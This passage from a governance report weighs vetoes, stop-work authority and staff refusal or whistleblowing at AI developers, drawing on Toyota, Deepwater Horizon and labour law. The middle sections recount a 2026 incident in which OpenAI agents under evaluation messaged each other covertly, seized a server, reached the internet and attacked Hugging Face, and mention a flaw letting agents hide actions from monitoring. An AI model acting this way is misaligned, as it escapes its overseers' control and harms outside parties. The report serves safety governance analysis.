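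Suppose each reviewer passes 20% of unsafe models and blocks 10% of safe ones, and reviewers make mistakes independently. If the company requires approval from two reviewers, the share of unsafe models that get through falls from 20% to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), because both reviewers must miss the fault. The share of safe models blocked rises from 10% to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), because either reviewer can block a model.

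If 5% of candidate models are unsafe, the results for 1,000 candidates are:

| Rule | Unsafe models released (out of 50) | Safe models blocked (out of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One approval | 10 | 95 |
| Two approvals | 2 | 180.5 |
| Effect of the second approval | 8 fewer | 85.5 more |

The second approval prevents 8 unsafe releases at the price of 85.5 wrongful blocks. It pays only if an unsafe release costs more than 85.5 ÷ 8, or about 10.7 times as much as a wrongful block. In general, it pays when

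u × m(1 − m) × H > (1 − u) × f(1 − f) × W

The symbols mean the following:

- u is the share of candidates that are unsafe;
- m is the chance that a reviewer passes an unsafe model;
- f is the chance that a reviewer blocks a safe one;
- H is the cost of an unsafe release, and W the cost of a wrongful block.

The left side, m(1 − m), is the chance that one reviewer misses a fault and the other catches it. The right side, f(1 − f), is the chance that one reviewer passes a safe model and the other blocks it. Sah and Stiglitz derive the condition by comparing a rule that requires both approvals with a rule that requires only one. Comparison with a single reviewer gives the same threshold.

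In the launch case, suppose again that a delay costs the company $40 million and a real fault causes $2 billion in damage, of which the company bears $300 million. An unsafe release costs society as a whole 50 times as much as a wrongful block, so the veto is well worth having. For the company alone, the ratio is only 7.5, below the 10.7 needed to justify the veto. A company that considers only its own losses would therefore reject a veto that benefits society, so a regulator, a contract or directors with a duty to the public may have to require it.

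Even if the veto is worth having, most uses of it would be mistaken. When one reviewer has approved a model and the other blocks it, the chance that the model is unsafe is 8 ÷ (8 + 85.5), or about 9%. Executives would see at least ten false alarms for each fault caught, and might press to abolish the veto long before its value was clear.

The result also depends on the share of candidates that are unsafe. To justify a veto, an unsafe release must be about 56 times as harmful as a wrongful block if only 1% of candidates are unsafe, but just over twice as harmful if 20% are. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, conclude more generally that better candidates or more expensive reviews call for fewer levels of approval. A developer that catches most faults during training therefore has less need for a veto at the end.

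The error rates in this example are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain because nobody finds out whether a blocked model would have done harm. The $40 million figure is also based on a delay of a few weeks. If a mistaken veto permanently stopped the model's release and lost $1 billion, an unsafe release would cost only twice as much, and the second approval would do more harm than good.

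### Shared blind spots and relaxed reviewers

Two reviewers who read the same test report are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose that 10% of unsafe models have a fault that the company's tests cannot reveal. Each reviewer still misses 20% of unsafe models overall, but half of those misses come from hidden faults that both reviewers miss. Requiring both to approve a release would then let through about 11% of unsafe models, instead of the 4% expected if their mistakes were independent. If their false alarms remained independent, an unsafe release would have to do about 19 times as much harm as a wrongful block to justify requiring the second approval, up from 10.7 times.

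If the reviewers missed all the same faults, the second approval would add delay without catching anything new. Shared false alarms matter less, because one reviewer's block is enough to stop a safe model and a second block does no further harm. A second reviewer is therefore most useful if she looks for faults in a different way, perhaps with new tasks or by reading the model's logs.

Reviewers may also change their behaviour when they know that someone else will check. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, found that such reviewers should apply a more lenient standard in their model. This can improve decisions. If each reviewer passed 32% of unsafe models but blocked only 5% of safe ones, requiring two approvals would release about 10% of unsafe models and block about 10% of safe ones. One strict reviewer would release twice as many unsafe models and block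 about as many safe ones.

But reviewers who relax by reading less carefully make things worse. If each missed 45% of unsafe models and still blocked 10% of safe ones, requiring two approvals would let through 20% of unsafe models, the same as one careful reviewer, but block nearly twice as many safe ones. The chief executive might read carelessly if he assumed that the evaluator would stop anything dangerous.

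### How many people should be able to block

Letting any one person veto a model has the same effect as requiring everyone to approve it, as Sah and Stiglitz show. The rule therefore becomes much stricter as more people hold a veto. In the table, each reviewer has the original error rates, 20% for unsafe models and 10% for safe ones, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
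|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both of two must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Three of five must approve | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Four of five must approve | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| All of ten must approve | Almost none | 65% |

With ten veto holders, the company would block about two-thirds of its safe models. A rule that let any qualified employee block a release could still stop most safe models, even if each employee had better judgement. If 100 employees each independently objected to only 1% of safe models, 63% of those models would still draw at least one objection.

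Panels do much better because one member's mistake does not decide the outcome. When an unsafe release is counted as 50 times as bad as a wrongful block, as in the launch case, requiring approval from four of five members produces the smallest total loss in the table, not counting the cost of the reviews. Blocking a release would then take two members. Five colleagues who work from the same tests would make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller than the table shows.

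A panel also saves time if its members review the model at the same time. Sah and Stiglitz observe that consecutive reviews add delay, during which competitors may act. A chain of five reviewers could take five times as long as a panel of five.

The panel's founders must also decide what happens if its members cannot agree. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high voting threshold can bias a board towards inaction. Inaction would delay a release that needs the panel's approval, but allow one that goes ahead unless the panel votes to stop it.

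*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a government project, would let any member of staff worried about imminent and extreme risks trigger an initial halt. A board of technical experts would then review the evidence before work resumed, so a single employee could act on what she had noticed but couldn't block the work indefinitely. More consequential, potentially irreversible decisions would need more than a simple majority.

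### Blame, bargaining and competitors

A veto would weaken the accountability that comes from having one person decide. If the evaluators let through a model that later did harm, the chief executive could say they had the power to stop it.

*Who Can Say No?* recommends that companies record, before they act, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether they could still undo it. Later reviewers would ask whether these people had disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, as well as whether the outcome was good. If reviewers looked only at outcomes, veto holders might block every difficult case, much as a surgeon might keep his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. The record should cover vetoes as well as approvals, so that a veto holder has to explain why she stopped a model that later proved harmless.

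Staff could also use a veto to bargain for more processors for their team, or to block a launch because they dislike a customer. Some people would welcome a broader veto. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that ethics reviews cannot restrain the military use of AI, and that restraint requires institutions with veto power. But whether to sell to an army is a policy question, and testing a model gives an evaluator no special knowledge of it. Under the cautious version, an evaluator would have to identify the missing test or unexplained result behind her veto, and the board committee could lift a veto based on anything else.

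Competitors are a harder problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that rivals can spend less on safety, which puts pressure on companies to weaken their voluntary commitments over time. A veto might also lose its value if a competitor released an equally dangerous model the next day. If there is a 50% chance that someone else's model would do the same damage anyway, the veto prevents only half as much harm on average, and an unsafe release must do about 21 times as much harm as a wrongful block for the veto to be worthwhile.

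How much this objection matters depends on the fault. In the launch case, the danger is that this agent tends to change access settings. A three-week delay still protects customers from that fault if they buy a competitor's agent, though they get that agent's faults instead. The objection is much stronger for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. For such dangers, a veto inside one company is a poor substitute for rules that bind every company.

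### Four limits on a veto

A company could keep the main benefit of a veto and reduce its drawbacks by limiting how long it lasts, restricting the grounds for using it, or allowing it to be overruled. The company could also protect the veto holder from dismissal. The table applies each design separately to the launch case.

| Design | Effect on the launch | How the chief executive could get round it |
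|---|---|---|
| The veto expires after 21 days | Holds the release while the evaluator runs the retest | Withhold the processors until time runs out |
| He may override it by giving the board written reasons | Allows launch on schedule, with his reasons on record | Write a plausible memo |
| The veto applies only above a stated threshold | Blocks the launch if the framework has a threshold for unauthorised changes | Dispute the test, or keep the threshold out of the framework |
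| He cannot dismiss the holder | Delays nothing by itself, but makes it safer to object | Move her to other work or dissolve her team |

An expiry date on the veto prevents the most expensive mistake, which is holding back a sound model indefinitely. Only days when the evaluator has the staff and processors for the retest should count towards the limit. Otherwise, the chief executive could outlast the veto by withholding them. The veto should also lapse if the evaluator fails to begin work. If 21 days of proper testing found nothing, the company could release the model with much better evidence than it had at the start.

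Requiring written reasons for an override adds less protection than it seems to, because the chief executive could launch before any director read them. A waiting period would improve this design. If an override took effect five days after it reached the board, directors would have time to stop the launch, and the chief executive could still launch on time if he issued the override promptly. *Who Can Say No?* also proposes recording the name of anyone who overrides a warning, which would give that person a personal reason to reconsider.

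A threshold makes disputes easier to settle, at least for faults that someone foresaw. In the earlier example of a 1% limit on unauthorised changes, suppose the evaluator saw them in 4 of 40 attempts. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing four or more would be under 0.1%. The chief executive could no longer call the result bad luck, but he could still say that the second program was part of the task, so the changes were authorised. As *Who Can Say No?* acknowledges, with rules, the discretion lies in defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. A company could also write its triggers so that they never apply. If the framework had no threshold for this kind of fault, the evaluator would have no veto over it.

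Protecting evaluators from dismissal makes the other designs more reliable. Without that protection, the chief executive could quickly overturn a veto by replacing the evaluator with someone willing to lift it. The removal protections that Caputo proposes for OpenAI's safety teams would make this harder.

These limits work best together. In the launch case, the evaluator would have time for the retest if her veto lasted 21 days, only a board committee could lift it, and the chief executive could not remove her. If she was wrong, the delay would cost the company about $40 million. A veto with no expiry date could cost far more, and without protected processors, the company might wait three weeks and get no new evidence.

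### Binding ethics boards and expert opinion

Some researchers would give the power to block releases to a separate ethics board instead of the technical staff. Schuett and colleagues suggest that such a board could oversee model releases and, depending on its powers, veto or at least delay them. They consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. An external board could bind the company by contract, but it could not physically prevent a release, and the worst legal consequence for a company that ignored it would be liability for breach of contract.

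In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only such board with binding power. It can overrule the company's content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta puts several years of funding in advance into a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. The annual budget was $20 million. The board shows that a large technology company will sometimes accept binding decisions from outsiders. But a blocked launch could cost an AI developer tens of millions of dollars or more, while Meta loses very little money by restoring a deleted post.

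Schuett and colleagues therefore expect many companies to resist an ethics board whose decisions are binding, and add that the law may limit how much power a company can transfer to one. One compromise is to let the directors override the ethics board if they match the majority by which it voted. If four of five ethics board members voted to block a release, 80% of the directors would have to vote to overrule them, which means six on a board of seven. The company should also be able to remove ethics board members only for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision.

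OpenAI has given its Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release, but the committee's members are directors, not evaluators. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that people affected by a developer's releases have no practical way to contest them. A staff veto would not change that, because evaluators are employees and nobody outside the company chooses them. An external board could include people from outside the industry.

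Experts have expressed broad support for stopping dangerous work, but that leaves open who should have the power to stop it. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts for their views and received 51 responses, about half from people at AI developers and the rest mainly from universities and civil society. Respondents rated 50 proposed practices on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39. The practices closest to a power to block scored as follows:

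| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Pausing development if a model shows dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| A risk committee of the board | 1.4 |
| A chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Dual control, under which sensitive actions need two people | 1.4 |
| An internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Treating internal deployment much like external deployment | 1.0 |

Two respondents proposed some kind of internal review board when the survey invited further suggestions. The researchers suspect that the abstract wording of the practices increased agreement, and experts who favour a pause in principle might disagree about letting an evaluator order one. Respondents who worked at AI developers rated pausing at 1.4, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant in such a small survey.

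## Authority to stop work

Stop-work authority lets staff halt an activity first and argue about it afterwards. They need it for training runs and internal agents, which would otherwise keep running during the argument, along with any harm they are doing. A veto suits a release, because the model stays unreleased until the disagreement is settled.

Stop-work authority usually belongs to everyone on the job. A reasonable worry is enough to use it, and it takes effect before anyone has studied the evidence. The work stays stopped until someone entitled to restart it does so, and that person has to find out whether the worry was justified. A veto, by contrast, belongs to a named person or panel, blocks a proposed decision and may last for weeks.

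A company can give many people the power to halt a training run because each halt is short. Suppose 100 employees have this power and each wrongly uses it in 1% of runs. There would be an average of one mistaken halt per run, and if a reviewer settled each one within an hour, the average run would lose at most an hour. If each employee held a veto instead, even rare mistakes would block most safe models.

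### Toyota's cord

The best-known version is the cord that Toyota hung along its assembly lines, within reach of every worker. (Some plants now use buttons.) It works like this:

1. A worker who finds a defect, or can't finish a task in time, pulls the cord. A light shows which workstation needs help, and a chime sounds.
2. The team leader comes over while the line keeps moving.
3. If they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the leader cancels the signal and the line never stops.
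4. If they don't, the line stops there until they have dealt with the problem.

In *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.*, a Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, Mishina (1992) reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift on average, and that typically only one of those pulls stopped the line.

Pulling the cord is therefore an ordinary way for a worker to ask for help without accusing anyone. The worker doesn't have to decide whether to stop the line, because it stops by default unless the leader solves the problem in time. An AI evaluator whose only options are to halt an expensive run or keep quiet faces a much harder choice. Toyota's workers also know exactly what each finished step should look like, whereas an evaluator may be unsure whether odd behaviour is a fault at all.

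### Deepwater Horizon and the offshore rules

On 20 April 2010 an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, and the explosions killed 11 workers. Transocean, which owned the rig and was drilling for BP, had already told its workers to interrupt any operation if that would prevent an accident.

Earlier that evening, the crew had lowered the pressure inside the well to test whether it was sealed. Pressure in the drill pipe climbed back to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a sign that the well was leaking, but a second pipe showed no flow. The crew and BP's supervisors on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation for the difference, treated the test as a success and carried on.

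*Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, found that neither company had a procedure for running or interpreting this test. BP also had no effective rule requiring its supervisors to call engineers onshore about confusing results. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. A separate investigation by the federal offshore regulator of the time listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause.

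Those workers had the authority to stop work, but there was no agreed gauge reading at which they had to do so. Anyone who called a halt would have had to argue against an explanation that more senior people had accepted.

In 2013 the US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which had taken over offshore safety, made stop-work authority compulsory for oil and gas operations in federal waters. Each company's safety programme had to include these terms:

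- Anyone may stop work, or decline a task, when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm.
- A person who receives the instruction to stop must obey it immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure that it stops safely.
- Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger does not exist or has passed. The company must record that decision in writing.
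- Workers must be able to use the power without fear of reprisal, and new workers must receive training in it.

One identified person on each facility has ultimate work authority, and everyone there must know who that person is. The US Coast Guard found that during the Deepwater Horizon emergency, it was unclear whether the captain or the manager of the drilling operation was in charge.

The rules do not cover a danger that is real but not yet imminent. A puzzling pressure reading, for example, may not look like a threat to life until it is too late. The person who decides whether to restart may also be under pressure to make up lost time, and the written record is the main check on them.

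### What keeps people from stopping work

Few studies count how often workers halt a job. Surveys about the milder step of speaking up suggest that many wouldn't.

In *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011), Ragain and colleagues surveyed more than 2,600 employees in several industries, who said they stepped in on about 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. A common reason for staying silent was that they expected the other person to become defensive or angry. The researchers were consultants who sell training in such conversations, so they had an interest in finding a problem. But the respondents were describing their own conduct, and people are more likely to overstate how often they step in than to understate it.

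Aircrew gave similar answers. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, questioned 1,751 crew members at a European airline and found that they had kept quiet in about half the situations where they saw a reason to speak up. Their reasons included fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and a belief that speaking up would achieve nothing.

Transocean had crew members on Deepwater Horizon surveyed about five weeks before the blowout. According to the National Commission, 46% of those surveyed felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey also rated the rig relatively strong in many of the basics of safety management.

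These figures all depend on memory and opinion, and none measures how often the workers who stayed silent were right to worry. But they suggest that workers won't use a written right to stop work if stopping means a confrontation. Workers at the Kentucky plant pulled the cord many times a day, perhaps because pulling it brought help instead of an argument.

### Stopping an evaluation, a training run or internal use

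An AI developer would need different terms for different activities. The table gives one possible arrangement.

| Activity | What should trigger a halt | Who could restart it | Main cost of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The model reaches a system outside the test | The head of security, after hearing the evaluators | Later test results, including results about safety |
| Training run | The same, or a rise in rewarded cheating | The heads of security and research together | Idle processors |
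| Internal deployment | An agent changes something it had no permission to change | The owner of the affected system, with a safety evaluator | Lost working time, and tasks left half done |

Evaluations are usually the least disruptive work to stop, since staff can run them again. Letting one continue may also carry the most risk, because developers switch off some safeguards when they test hacking ability.

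Interrupting a training run is expensive, but stopping it late can leave a fault built into the model. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of its training runs. Engineers save copies of a model as training proceeds, so a halt wastes processor time but little finished work. They may need to go back to an earlier copy if the fault began days before anyone noticed it.

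Stopping an agent halfway through moving files or changing passwords on company systems could also do damage. The offshore rules address the same risk by putting someone in charge of stopping safely. In the launch case, halting internal use would keep the agent from altering more access settings on the company's systems, but someone would still have to check the settings it had already changed.

The right threshold depends on the cost of stopping. Suppose that continuing with a real fault would cause $10 million in damage, and that a halt would prevent it. A halt is worthwhile when the probability of a real fault, multiplied by $10 million, exceeds the cost of stopping. With invented costs, the thresholds are:

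| Halt | Cost | Worth it if the chance of a real fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, one day | $50,000 | 0.5% |
| Internal deployment, one day | $500,000 | 5% |
| Training run, one day | $2 million | 20% |
| Training run, one hour | $83,000 | 0.8% |

The last two rows support a two-stage rule. Any engineer could halt a training run for an hour on a slight suspicion, but a senior person would need stronger evidence to extend the halt to a full day. The rule requires reviewers who are on call and can learn enough in the first hour to decide what to do next.

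### The decisions before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records several moments when staff could have stopped the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms only some of them, because OpenAI's response was outside the investigation's scope.

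| Date | What staff had seen | What they decided | METR's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Messages between agents, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | No halt on record | Researchers dated improvised message boards to at least May |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping was not required | None |
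| 5–6 July | A break-in that gave agents administrator control of an internal server | They took the server offline and replaced it | OpenAI told METR that it had paused a number of evaluations |
| 7 July | A rebuilt server | The evaluations restarted | OpenAI approved the restart |
| 20 July | Signs that OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face | They stopped the evaluation and blocked it from running again | None |

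Much of METR's evidence for these decisions comes from OpenAI. The researchers who mentioned the message boards spoke to METR after the attack, so their remarks show when the behaviour began but not how many people knew about it at the time. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) gives broadly the same sequence, but it is based on a talk by OpenAI staff. No one outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed the June advice.

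By 27 June, responders had worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. Yet according to OpenAI's technical report, when the leaders responsible for incident response were deciding how to repair the server on 5 and 6 July, they did not realise that the message board existed or why the messages mattered.

They then fixed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI believed this had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The first runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by just after midnight.

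Neither investigation identifies who could have ordered a halt in May or June, or who approved the restart. The on-call staff's "advice" on 27 June implies that someone else could have decided differently, but it may equally have been the final decision. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance in September that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. This rules out AI agents as the deciders but doesn't specify which employees decide.

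Whoever has the right to stop a model also needs a list of where it is running. OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July, but reported only on 23 July that the related models' workloads were shut down, and did not stop all training and use of the research model most responsible until 25 July. On 29 July it found another copy from the same family still running and shut it down.

### Authority, information or a trigger

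Nothing on record suggests that OpenAI's responders lacked permission to stop the evaluation in June. They had looked at the evidence and thought a halt unnecessary. They took a compromised server offline on 5 July and stopped the evaluation on 20 July, soon after they began to investigate. It is still possible that nobody on the spot had the authority to stop the evaluation in June. OpenAI has since promised to clarify "decision rights for misalignment incidents", including who may pause an activity and who may approve its return, which suggests that not everyone understood those rights.

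Missing information explains more, especially in May, when one team saw the messages but the wider response staff seem not to have known about them. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. The group argues that the attack was foreseeable and quotes an employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If the employee is right, some people knew about a pattern that the decision-makers in July did not know about.

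A lack of information doesn't fully explain what happened on 27 June, because the responders knew that models in a hacking test were communicating without permission and using a shared server to reach other systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a failure to act on warnings as well as to notice them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

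The lack of a clear rule for when to stop best explains the June decision. If the rule had been to stop a test whenever there was an unauthorised route out of its environment, the on-call staff would not have had to judge how serious the activity was. The crew on Deepwater Horizon were in much the same position, with authority to stop but an ambiguous result. OpenAI's remedy supports this explanation, because the company is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. However, it may have chosen that remedy partly because admitting to a missing rule is less embarrassing than admitting to bad judgement.

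A June halt might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI paused evaluations in July, fixed the problems it had found, and ran into the same kind of trouble after restarting. It needed a condition for restarting, such as an explanation of why the agents had broken in, or a trial in which they failed to find another way out. By then, OpenAI had also trained the research model most involved in the attack while the message board and the internet route were open to it. Halting training in late May and investigating properly would have had a better chance of preventing the attack than a short pause in the evaluations.

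### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's later pauses were much broader, and it set stricter terms for ending them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a halt separate from that summer's two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running on research computers in any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided task by task what could resume. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.

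OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many Astra tasks were still waiting in mid-August for environments that met the new standard. The halts also interrupted safety research, so OpenAI moved that work to the new environments first. A developer that wants to pause work often would benefit from keeping a secure environment ready for its safety staff.

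In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely used software* (2026) reports that, before training resumed on 1 October, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

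This was a far better restart test than the one in July because it searched for undiscovered routes. But OpenAI designed the test, judged the result and announced the restart three weeks afterwards. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. An offshore company must write down why it restarted. A developer could do the same and also have an outside reviewer check its reasons before work resumes.

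OpenAI has not said whether technical staff or executives proposed these pauses. The pauses stopped work across many teams for weeks, which suggests that executives approved them. They are therefore poor evidence of what an individual engineer could halt.

### A published power for staff

OpenAI has disclosed that staff have a limited power to halt work. Under a system it described in August, software monitors training and evaluation runs in which capable models use tools. If the software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". According to OpenAI's technical report, the people paged may also end the experiment.

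This resembles Toyota's cord, because the work stops unless someone resolves the doubt in time. It also reverses the burden of proof from June, when the on-call staff let the evaluation continue without knowing that it was safe. OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page. It aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of the system flagging suspicious activity, so if the teams use their full half hour, about an hour passes before the pause. An agent can do a lot in an hour, but that is much shorter than OpenAI's July attack, which lasted for days.

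OpenAI estimates that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack, when it knew what to look for. A future failure may not resemble this one, and staff who receive many false alarms may dismiss alerts too quickly.

The power is also much narrower than offshore workers' power. It belongs to the teams that are paged, and it depends on software detecting the danger first. OpenAI's account doesn't explain what happens if a research manager disagrees with the safety team about a pause, or how the company would protect a responder whose pause turned out to be needless and expensive. As of August, OpenAI had not yet specified who approves a restart, though it had promised to.

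Suppose the evaluator in the launch case worked under this rule. If her model changed access settings during a test and the software flagged it as a breach, her colleagues would have half an hour to explain the change or pause the test. If the software missed the change and she noticed it herself, OpenAI's promised procedure for employee reports would send her concern to other people to assess. The published rule wouldn't give her the right to stop the model while they decided.

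## Refusal, disclosure and collective pressure by staff

An evaluator who can't halt a model can still decline to work on the launch, report what she found, or join her colleagues in pressuring the company. She can also have a say in who runs the company if she has voting shares or a representative on the board. None of these options gives her the authority to decide whether the model is released.

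| Choice | What it can do about the launch | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Declining a task | Keep her out of it, and delay it if nobody else can do the work | Stop a colleague from taking over |
| Reporting a concern | Inform someone who has the power to act | Make that person act |
| Acting together | Make launching more costly for the company than waiting | Succeed if the company can easily replace the people involved |
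| Voting | Change the directors, or block a change to the company's rules | Settle one release within a week |

### Declining a task

American law protects refusal mainly when a task could kill or seriously injure the worker. The leading case, *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), began at an appliance factory in Ohio, where a wire screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch falling parts. Maintenance workers sometimes had to step onto it, and in June 1974 one of them fell through and died. Two of his colleagues complained to managers and contacted the federal safety agency. When a foreman then ordered them onto the screen, they refused. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of their shift and put written reprimands in their files.

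The Supreme Court upheld a federal regulation that protects such a refusal if four conditions hold:

- the worker fears death or serious injury, and a reasonable person would share that fear;
- he has no reasonable alternative to refusing;
- there is too little time to call in government inspectors;
- where possible, he has already asked the employer to remove the danger, without success.

The Court pointed out that this gives him little power. He can't order his employer to repair the screen or keep other people off it, and he may lose his job if a court later finds his fear unreasonable.

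In Canada a refusal starts an investigation. The Canada Labour Code covers federally regulated industries such as banking, airlines and telecommunications, and the provinces have similar laws. The procedure has four stages:

1. The worker tells her employer, who investigates in her presence and writes a report.
2. If she disagrees and keeps refusing, members of the workplace health and safety committee investigate, with one chosen by the staff and one by the employer.
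3. If the employer still finds no danger and she still refuses, the employer must notify the federal labour authorities, who can investigate and rule on the matter.
4. If they find a danger, they order the employer to deal with it. If they don't, she must return to the task, but she can appeal to a labour board.

While the authorities investigate, the employer may give the task to someone else only if that person is qualified and knows about the refusal and the reasons for it. The employer must also have good grounds to think that the replacement will be safe.

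Neither country's rule would help the evaluator in the launch case, because her model endangers customers. Laws on workplace danger are designed for workers who can escape a risk by walking away, but an engineer who walks away from a launch leaves customers as exposed as before. The Canadian rule covers only danger to the worker or another employee, and the American rule requires an urgency that an ambiguous test result seldom has.

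The US National Labor Relations Board made the same distinction in *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004). Two nurses had called a state hotline because their nursing home was dangerously hot. The board held that federal labour law did not protect the call, because the nurses were worried about the residents, not their own working conditions.

California offers a better basis for refusal. Its Labor Code forbids employers to punish employees who refuse to help break state or federal law. SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an engineer might have protection if he refused to switch on a model before a retest that the framework required. If the framework didn't require a retest, the launch would be lawful and the company could dismiss him.

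Medicine has more experience with refusals that concern someone other than the worker. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets doctors and nurses decline to take part in abortions except in an emergency. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against two Glasgow midwives who also objected to supervising staff who took part, because the right covers only hands-on work. The court noted that conscience clauses in health care generally oblige the objector to refer the patient to someone who doesn't share the objection. The patient therefore still receives the treatment, whereas an evaluator who refuses to work on a model she thinks is dangerous would achieve little if a colleague launched it instead.

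Refusals have stopped work altogether when a rule required a qualified person and no qualified person would do it. In February 2006 a federal judge allowed California to execute Michael Morales by its usual method only if an anaesthesiologist attended to make sure he was unconscious. The two anaesthesiologists who had agreed to attend withdrew hours before the execution. The state could not find a licensed professional willing to carry out the judge's alternative, and it has not executed anyone since.

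An AI developer's engineers could do the same only if a policy required a qualified evaluator's signature and nearly all evaluators withheld theirs. Without such a rule, the company could adopt Canada's condition on replacements, under which nobody takes over a task before learning that a colleague declined it and why. At least one more engineer would then have to think about the test result before switching the model on, though this would not stop the launch.

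### Reporting a concern

A report helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and employees are more likely to report a problem if they won't lose their jobs for it. SB 53 addresses both points for a fairly small group of employees. Since January 2026 it has protected those whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as injuries caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control. An evaluator who found a dangerous fault in a model would probably qualify, but a product engineer who noticed it by chance would not, and neither would an outside contractor.

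The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- the developer has violated SB 53, for example by not following its own framework.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack, help with making a weapon of mass destruction, or a model's escape from control.

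The law protects an employee who works on risk if she reports a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague who does similar work and has the authority to investigate or correct it. It does not protect her if she goes to a journalist. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to each person who uses it, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter.

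These definitions could leave the evaluator unprotected. In the launch case, a real fault would do $2 billion in damage spread across many customers, which a court might not call a single incident. Her case would be stronger if the framework required a retest, because skipping it would violate the law. A report that reaches the directors at the end of the quarter may also arrive long after a launch planned for next week. If she goes to the attorney general instead, SB 53 lets him seek a fine but gives him no power to halt the release.

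Older laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of law to the government or to a superior. Anthropic's staff gained another protection when its shares began trading in November 2026, because the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The act would cover an evaluator who reasonably believed and reported that the company had misled investors about its safety tests, but not one who objected to a launch merely because she thought it unwise.

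The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, in any role and any state. They could report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, even if the conduct was legal. A worker who faced retaliation could complain to the US Department of Labor and later sue for reinstatement. The evaluator would not have to show that the launch broke the company's framework or that the harm would be catastrophic, but a court would still have to decide whether the danger was substantial.

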